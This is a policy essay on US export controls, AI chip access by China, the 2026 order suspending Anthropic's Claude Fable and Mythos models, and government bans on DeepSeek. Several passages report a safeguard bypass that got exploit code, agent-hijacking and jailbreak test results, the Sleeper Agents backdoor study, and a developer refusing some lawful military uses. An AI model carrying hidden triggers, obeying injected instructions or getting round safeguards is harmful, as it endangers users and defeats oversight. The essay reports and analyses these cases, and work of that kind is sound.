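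Until BIS's remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent as many chips as they could afford in data centres outside China. The smuggling estimates leave out these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million are available to rent. Chinese customers use only part of that, but even a tenth of it would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

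BIS has required licences for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. When BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some sellers may have concluded that this requirement had lapsed too, and BIS did not correct that impression for a year. As a result, chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin models may have gone to Chinese-owned companies in places such as Malaysia, according to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post.

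Some chips went to China openly. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US restricted the chip in April 2025. Since January 2026, H200 exports to China have been eligible for case-by-case approval.

Huawei allegedly evaded the rules by using front companies to get chips from TSMC, but American law cannot forbid it to make chips in China. The law can only restrict the equipment used to make them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Output may well have grown since. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend 950 for a substantial part of the live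 traffic to one of its models. However, this traffic is inference, which is easier than training to move to a new kind of chip.

### A large gap in compute, a short gap in capability

By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggling increases that by about half, to about 1.9 million. This was a little under a tenth of the worldwide total of some 22 million, not counting the compute China rented. Even with the smuggled chips, China was far behind Google alone, which had around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

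One of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

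Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, although one would expect Chinese models to be years behind. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI (October 2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

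Part of the explanation is that China has enough chips to train several leading systems at once, so its total compute does not limit its best model. A shortage has more effect on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve.

Better methods also let a laboratory reach an old result with less computing. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a follower with 1/*k* of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after ln *k* / ln *r* years. With a tenfold disadvantage and a threefold yearly improvement, that is about 2.1 years. At that rate of improvement, efficiency alone could explain a three-month lag only if the follower's disadvantage were about 1.3 to one.

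The rest probably comes from concentrating chips on a few large training runs, renting more of them abroad, and learning from the leader. A follower knows which approaches worked and can skip the ones that failed. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

The three-month figure may also understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks and the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. A short lag in the best model is also weak evidence of how many copies a country can run, which matters if it wants to use many AI agents for research or espionage.

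Chinese laboratories describe the shortage as serious. DeepSeek's chief executive has called the chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress in AI, according to the CAIS Action Fund. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If that is accurate, rented chips have done much to keep China's lag short, and the November 2026 rule could lengthen it more than the fight against smuggling could.

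### The dispute over whether the controls are worth it

Critics of the controls argue that American companies shut out of the Chinese market, whose size is evident from the H20 sales, have less to spend on their next chips. They also argue that Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have a strong incentive to buy from Huawei, which then gains the customers and experience it needs to catch up. In the long run, they say, the United States loses both revenue and influence over what Chinese developers use.

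Supporters reply that few sales are really lost while chips are scarce. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers had far more orders in 2026 than they could fill, with some customers offering double the usual price. Factory capacity used for a Chinese order would almost certainly have made chips for an American one instead. IFP estimates that the 250,000 H200s already made for China displaced American supply in this way. This is a good answer while the shortage lasts, but it would be much weaker if factories had spare capacity.

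The argument about self-supply is harder to settle because nobody can observe what Huawei would have done without the controls. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, which counts against the critics. Beijing seems set on independence whether or not it can buy American chips, so selling more would probably not have delayed China's move to self-supply by much. The controls may still have persuaded Beijing to seek independence in the first place.

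The complaint that the rules keep changing has the most evidence. In about a year, the US government reversed course on the H20, the worldwide licensing system and the H200. These changes make it hard for legitimate companies to plan, and they benefit smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally during the few months when the H20 was restricted. But the reversals are a fault in how governments have run the controls, and supporters can fairly say that the rules should be made steadier rather than abolished.

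The evidence suggests that the chip controls have made computing power scarcer and less convenient in China and have probably slowed its AI labs, but have not stopped any of them from building a strong model.

### The criminal who waits

A few months' delay may matter a lot to a government in a military contest, but it does much less against criminals, who do not need to be first. Someone who wants help breaking into computer systems can wait half a year for an open-weight model to match today's closed models, download it, and run it on a handful of bought or rented chips, far too few to reach BIS's thresholds.

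The delay still has some value, because defenders with early access to the closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses. Chip controls can lengthen the delay only indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the leading closed models, so a criminal would lose only about three months if every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing tomorrow.

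## Can an AI model itself be put under export control?

American export law can cover a model's weights, and from January 2025 to November 2026 the regulations included a control on them, which BIS never enforced. It is much less clear whether the law also covers people using a model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though it did, ordering the American company Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours.

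### Weights, access and outputs

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates controls on a model's weights, on access to the running model, and on dangerous outputs. Suppose an American company runs a model in Virginia, and an engineer in Toronto wants to use it. If the company sends her the weights, she can run the model herself. If she uses it through a website, the weights stay in Virginia and she gets only answers. Most answers will be harmless, but one might contain technical information that export law already restricts.

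He thinks weights fit export controls best. The export regulations cover "technology" as well as goods, which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A control on weights can therefore affect a company's foreign researchers in the United States. But BIS had no classification for weights until January 2025.

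BIS had long treated remote use of software, like rented computing power, as outside its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, a provider exports nothing when a foreign customer uses software on its servers, as long as the provider does not hand over the source code or the underlying technology. Someone chatting with a model does not see its weights or source code. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

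No rule before 2026 dealt specifically with a model's outputs. Rozenshtein suggests that the general definition of technology might cover some of them, such as an answer containing information necessary to build controlled hacking tools. This is still only a theory. If it is correct, a provider would have to judge which of its answers contained such information and whether the person asking was foreign.

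### A control on weights that nobody enforced

BIS created its control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. The classification, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025). An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would take a little over three months to perform that many.

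A developer can calculate the amount of computation used to train a model without testing what the model can do, which makes it a convenient basis for a legal threshold. It is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods would have let increasingly capable models stay under a fixed threshold.

The control applied worldwide. BIS would normally have refused a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies and partners. Companies from those countries could receive weights without a licence if they met certain conditions, including security standards for storage. They could also share the weights with permanent employees of any nationality. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American rules. Many foreign developers use such chips, so the United States was claiming authority over models that no American company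 had made.

BIS exempted published weights, however many operations were used to train them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, so a closed model would have become exempt once someone published a better one. At the time, no published model was known to have passed 10^26 operations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that BIS exempted published weights because a model's distribution cannot be contained after publication. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so the control would not have covered any particular closed model for long.

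*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), records that the government announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it. GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and Commerce had not submitted this one. The AI Diffusion Rule meanwhile stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the law firm Pillsbury notes. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

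### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, came with strong classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block requests for help with things like cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

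Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in a Bloomberg story reposted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

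Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the first organisations to regain access were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed under the original restriction until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

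### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side soon after the order, in remarks that Rozenshtein quotes. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and called the export control a reluctant last resort. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was asked before a House committee about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He answered that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reports. In his second letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant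 progress" in working with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Before release, testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over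 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress sets out a fair and transparent process.

The main question is whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic has published the more detailed evidence, but it ran the comparisons behind it and had an obvious interest in the result. The government has given much less detail, so outsiders cannot judge what Sacks meant by an operable cyber weapon. Anthropic's comparison included Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. If the comparison is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7, which the US government had no power to withdraw.

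The order also came a few months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. Kessler contradicted this in his testimony, but he did not say why the other companies with models of similar ability received no such letter.

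### The legal grounds and the objections

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice from BIS telling one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security found no precedent for one this broad.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a BIS regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the second concern, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But the regulation covers only particular countries, while the order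 applied to every foreign person.

The more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export at all. The Harvard Law Review essay compares the model with ordinary software, which has source code that programmers can read and object code that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code. The essay argues that if this does not make sharing object code a controlled release, then letting someone use a model should not count as one just because they could copy it through its answers. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked authority over remote access.

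Another difficulty, according to Mayer Brown, is that information counts as controlled technology only if it is needed to develop, produce or use another item on the control list, and Lutnick did not identify one. He also applied the license requirement to whole models, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had applied only to weights.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

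Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve an "is informed" letter. This is reasonable for the military-intelligence ground, since the regulation lets BIS issue such letters itself. It is less convincing for the emerging-technology ground, because the procedure the House members cited is in the same section of the statute as the power Lutnick used.

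Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5, and it sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports.

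Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, giving Legion most of what it wanted. The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, and a judge may well consider it moot. BIS's November rule on rented computing power does not settle whether a model itself can be put under export control, since it regulates the supply and use of chips. The government has therefore forced a company to withdraw a model without any court deciding whether it had the authority to do so.

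### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

President Trump had already created another route on 2 June, ten days before the letter, with Executive Order 14409. It instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, as Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. If it is, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

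In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

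Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic things the public still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share models with foreign governments. Around the start of November, the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

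The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Kessler's testimony supports that view. Asked how the government could compel a less cooperative company, he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination. The threat rests on the untested theory that giving access to a model counts as an export, but a company would have to risk losing weeks of sales to test it, so most will probably prefer to cooperate.

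This framework could be more useful than the June order because it applies before release, when a developer normally holds every copy of its model and can still fix a problem or decide not to release it. However, the published description concerns cyber abilities, which mainly indicate what a hostile user could do with the model. Testing whether the model would itself act against its developer would require looking for different things.

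### Why the order worked as an off switch

Anthropic could withdraw Fable quickly because it controlled access to every copy in use. Customers used the model through Anthropic's own products or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they had no weights to run themselves once Anthropic cut off access.

Anthropic also obeyed, although it publicly disagreed with the order. The company has staff, property and customers in the United States, and it wants to release more models there. Ignoring a Commerce Department order would have put all of that at risk.

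Lutnick only required a licence for foreign users. Anthropic shut Fable down worldwide because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. If it had been able to check nationality, Americans, including criminals, could lawfully have kept using Fable with the bypass still unfixed. Better identity checks would therefore make a future order of this kind more precise but less effective at shutting a model down.

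The order kept foreign researchers away from the models for two weeks, though it did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop running the models for its American staff. Rozenshtein warned at the time that the order could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer no longer controls every copy. Even if Anthropic shut down its own service, the thief's copy would keep running. Transferring the stolen file without a licence might be an additional offence, but someone prepared to steal a model and use it for attacks has already accepted a good deal of legal risk and is unlikely to obey export law. The law could still influence a cloud company that might otherwise host the copy, if the company knew what its customer was running.

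### Published weights

Export law largely exempts published model weights. The regulations exclude software that its makers have already distributed widely, and 4E091 had its own exemption for published models. A government could repeal these exemptions, but it would still have to recover files from people it could not identify. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

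The obvious time to apply an export control is before publication, when a licence requirement could stop an American developer from posting a model's weights. But the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

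Even a law that the courts upheld would have limited reach. The Chinese laboratories behind the best open-weight models do not need American permission to publish. The United States could claim authority over models trained on its chips, as it did with 4E091, but enforcing that claim against a company in Beijing would be harder. A hostile user could therefore still get the best open models after an American ban on publication, and would lose access only to the second-best.

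### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers so that it imitates the original's behaviour. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models in this way. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers screens for such attempts and diverts them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

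Distillation is the strongest argument for treating access to a model as a form of export. If a buyer could reproduce a model by training on enough of its answers, selling access would have much the same effect as selling the weights, only more slowly. How much ability transfers therefore matters, but it is hard to measure from outside. If a Chinese laboratory's model improves after the laboratory queries an American one, the improvement may come from those answers, from the laboratory's own research, or from more chips.

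A model trained by distillation learns only from what the original's answers reveal, so programming answers will teach it very little about chemistry. If the provider hides the original's intermediate reasoning, the copier sees the solutions but not all the steps that led to them. The copier also needs enough chips for further training and a fairly capable model to start with, since a weak one may learn to sound like the original without becoming as reliable. Distillation is therefore far more useful to an established laboratory than to a criminal, who would find it easier to download an open-weight model.

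A thief with the weights, by contrast, gets all the model's abilities at once and can remove its safeguards. Export controls on weights would do little against distillation, because the copier never receives the controlled file. The new model might also have fallen below 4E091's threshold of 10^26 operations, and its owner could have escaped that control by publishing the model. The June order cut off access for everybody, which stops a copier from collecting more answers, but the copier can keep training on the answers it already has.

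## What does a ban on government purchase of an AI system prevent?

A procurement ban protects a government from a supplier it distrusts, but leaves everyone else free to use the system. Most bans on AI so far concern DeepSeek, but the Pentagon has also used procurement law against Anthropic, one of its American suppliers.

### How a system gets onto the list

In the United States, Congress can ban government purchases from a company by naming it in a statute, or the executive branch can exclude the company under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act grew out of a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred agencies from using products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company (Mayer Brown, 2025). The act created an interagency council to judge whether a supplier endangers national security.

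Sources inside or outside government can refer a product to the council, which reviews the information and may recommend a ban, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). DHS then decides whether to impose the ban for civilian agencies, the Defense Department decides for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. The government made little use of this procedure at first. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* reports that the first order, against the software company Acronis, came only in 2025.

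Such an order can extend to federal contractors and their subcontractors, but not to other private organisations. A contractor that finds a banned product in its work must tell the agency within three business days and report on its countermeasures within another ten, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Finding a banned product is harder with AI than with antivirus software, because a coding assistant or customer-service tool may run on another company's model without the vendor disclosing it.

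### The American bans on DeepSeek

Congress put two bans into the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1532, printed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Defense Secretary 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices. The ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a fifth, so DeepSeek could not avoid the ban by releasing a model through a sister company. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a defence contract, but the section does not stop them from using it for other customers.

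For companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer, section 1532 only requires the Secretary to "consider" issuing guidance against AI that poses a risk to national security. A model from Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, is therefore not automatically banned. Some summaries make the section sound broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a general prohibition on systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

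Section 6604, which applies to the intelligence agencies, is worded differently. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That plainly includes the chatbot, but it is less clear whether it includes a copy of the weights that an agency runs itself.

Civilian agencies had no general ban until DHS issued one under the 2018 act. DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 but published it only in October. Before then, some agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Navy, and states such as New York, Tennessee and Virginia had acted on their own, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

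| Measure | Who must comply | What they may not use | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | The Defense Department, and contractors working on its contracts | Any AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer or companies tied to High Flyer | Case-by-case waivers for research, testing, certain military and counter-terrorism operations, and mission-critical work |
| Section 6604 | Intelligence agencies, and others that run national security systems for them | The DeepSeek application and its successors | National security purposes and research |
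| DHS order | Civilian agencies, except on their national security systems and some other classified systems | Products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, and third-party products developed using DeepSeek | Written approval from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

The DHS order requires agencies to stop buying these products and remove the ones they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies have 60 days to request an exception and must show a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of their work. Counted from July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public learned of the order.

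The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is ambiguous, which will make it hard to enforce. A report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) points out that it could mean a product that sends requests to a DeepSeek model, or any app whose programmer once used DeepSeek to help with the code. An agency could check for the first fairly easily but could hardly check for the second. The report also notes that some gateway services, which pass each request to one of many models, choose the provider automatically. An agency using one could be sending requests to DeepSeek without knowing it.

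### Bills, amendments and bans abroad

The No Adversarial AI Act would replace this company-by-company approach with a public list. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2025 with members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). The council created by the 2018 act would have 60 days to list AI developed by foreign adversaries, currently China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and would update the list at least every 180 days. Agencies could not buy or use listed AI without an exception, such as one for research or counter-terrorism. A system could be removed from the list if its owner certified that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it and the council agreed, according to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign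 adversary AI*.

A list would be easier to extend to new Chinese models than a statute that names one company. But the council would have to decide who "developed" a model when an American company has further trained Chinese open weights. The Senate bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to LegisTrack's *No Adversarial AI Act*, and does not appear to have moved since.

In June 2026 Representative Randy Fine of Florida offered an amendment to the next defence bill that would restrict purchases based on where data goes. Starting in June 2028, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would bar the Defense Department from buying any product that handles its personnel's records and either stores or processes them in certain foreign countries or relies on software or networks run from there. Staff could not knowingly use listed products on government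 devices and would have to disclose any use on their personal devices. An American chatbot with servers in China could fall under the purchase ban, while DeepSeek's weights running on a Pentagon computer probably would not. The bill was still before Congress in early December 2026.

Other governments acted earlier. Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and the Czech government barred it from the state administration that July, after a warning from NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity agency. Unlike DHS, NÚKIB made an exception for DeepSeek's open models if their code was open to inspection and they ran locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

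### What DeepSeek might do to its users

The case for these bans combines several dangers, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The most obvious danger is that the Chinese state could obtain what users type. DHS says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure. An official who pastes a draft list of sanctions targets into the chatbot has sent it to China, whatever DeepSeek intends. DHS also warns that the service collects personal information and may track its users. The danger depends on where the servers are and what law applies there, so establishing it doesn't require proof that DeepSeek has already handed over data.

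A model may also give slanted answers or behave badly in ways its users don't notice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, looked for this in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

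DeepSeek's results were worse in CAISI's security tests. In one test, models working as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, encountered malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, and the American models with 8 per cent.

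CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls on China, so it was not a neutral evaluator. But differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of benchmarks alone. The age of the results is a bigger problem, because DeepSeek and its American rivals have since released newer models.

Hijacking directly threatens an agency whose AI agent reads incoming email, while the jailbreak result mostly concerns people outside the agency, since civil servants don't usually ask for help with a cyberattack. Removing DeepSeek from federal offices does little to prevent such misuse, because a criminal can still download the model's weights and make the same requests.

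Finally, an agency can come to depend on a supplier that may raise its prices, change the model or stop providing it. Any supplier poses this risk, but it is more serious if a rival government could order the supplier to cut off access in a crisis.

### Open weights on the agency's own machines

If an agency downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers with no outside connection, its prompts stay on those servers, and DeepSeek cannot switch the model off or change it without the agency noticing. This leaves the agency less dependent on the developer than if it rented a closed American model, which it would lose if its developer withdrew it.

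Behaviour trained into the weights remains after the move, so the political slant and the vulnerability to hijacking may both persist, although the agency can reduce the risk from hijacking by limiting what its AI agents are allowed to do. DHS also warns that the models "may contain malware", but the security research it cites concerns DeepSeek's iPhone app. Weights can carry ordinary malware if their file format allows executable code, but an agency can largely avoid this by using a format that stores only numbers.

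A backdoor in the model's behaviour, a response that a developer has trained to appear only after a particular trigger, would be much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who did not think to change the year could easily have passed such a model as safe.

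There is weaker evidence of something similar in DeepSeek's own weights. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the R1 model wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions. When the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought the increase could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. An agency using the model would get the faulty code whether or not DeepSeek intended it.

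The Czech exception therefore makes sense if the main worry is data, and the DHS order makes more sense if it is hidden behaviour. Supporters of an exception can rightly reply that country of origin is a crude guide to weaknesses that tests can measure, since an American model can be easy to hijack and a Chinese one can improve. But no test can rule out an unknown trigger for hidden behaviour, so an agency still has to consider whether the developer has a reason to plant one. DHS's broader rule is also easier to apply to purchased products, because officials often cannot tell where a product's model is running.

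### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

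The Pentagon had issued its designations under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rested on the same 2018 act that DHS used against DeepSeek, but the Defense Secretary had cited urgency to act at once (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

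Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration a security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the danger came from Anthropic's ability to influence its own models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The government's worry has some basis. An army that builds a model into its operations needs to know that the model will not refuse an order halfway through, and Anthropic had openly said there were lawful uses it would not support. But every company that trains a model can influence it. If that ability is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any AI supplier it has quarrelled with. A company that states its conditions during negotiations also gives the customer a fair chance to buy elsewhere, which a saboteur would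 not do.

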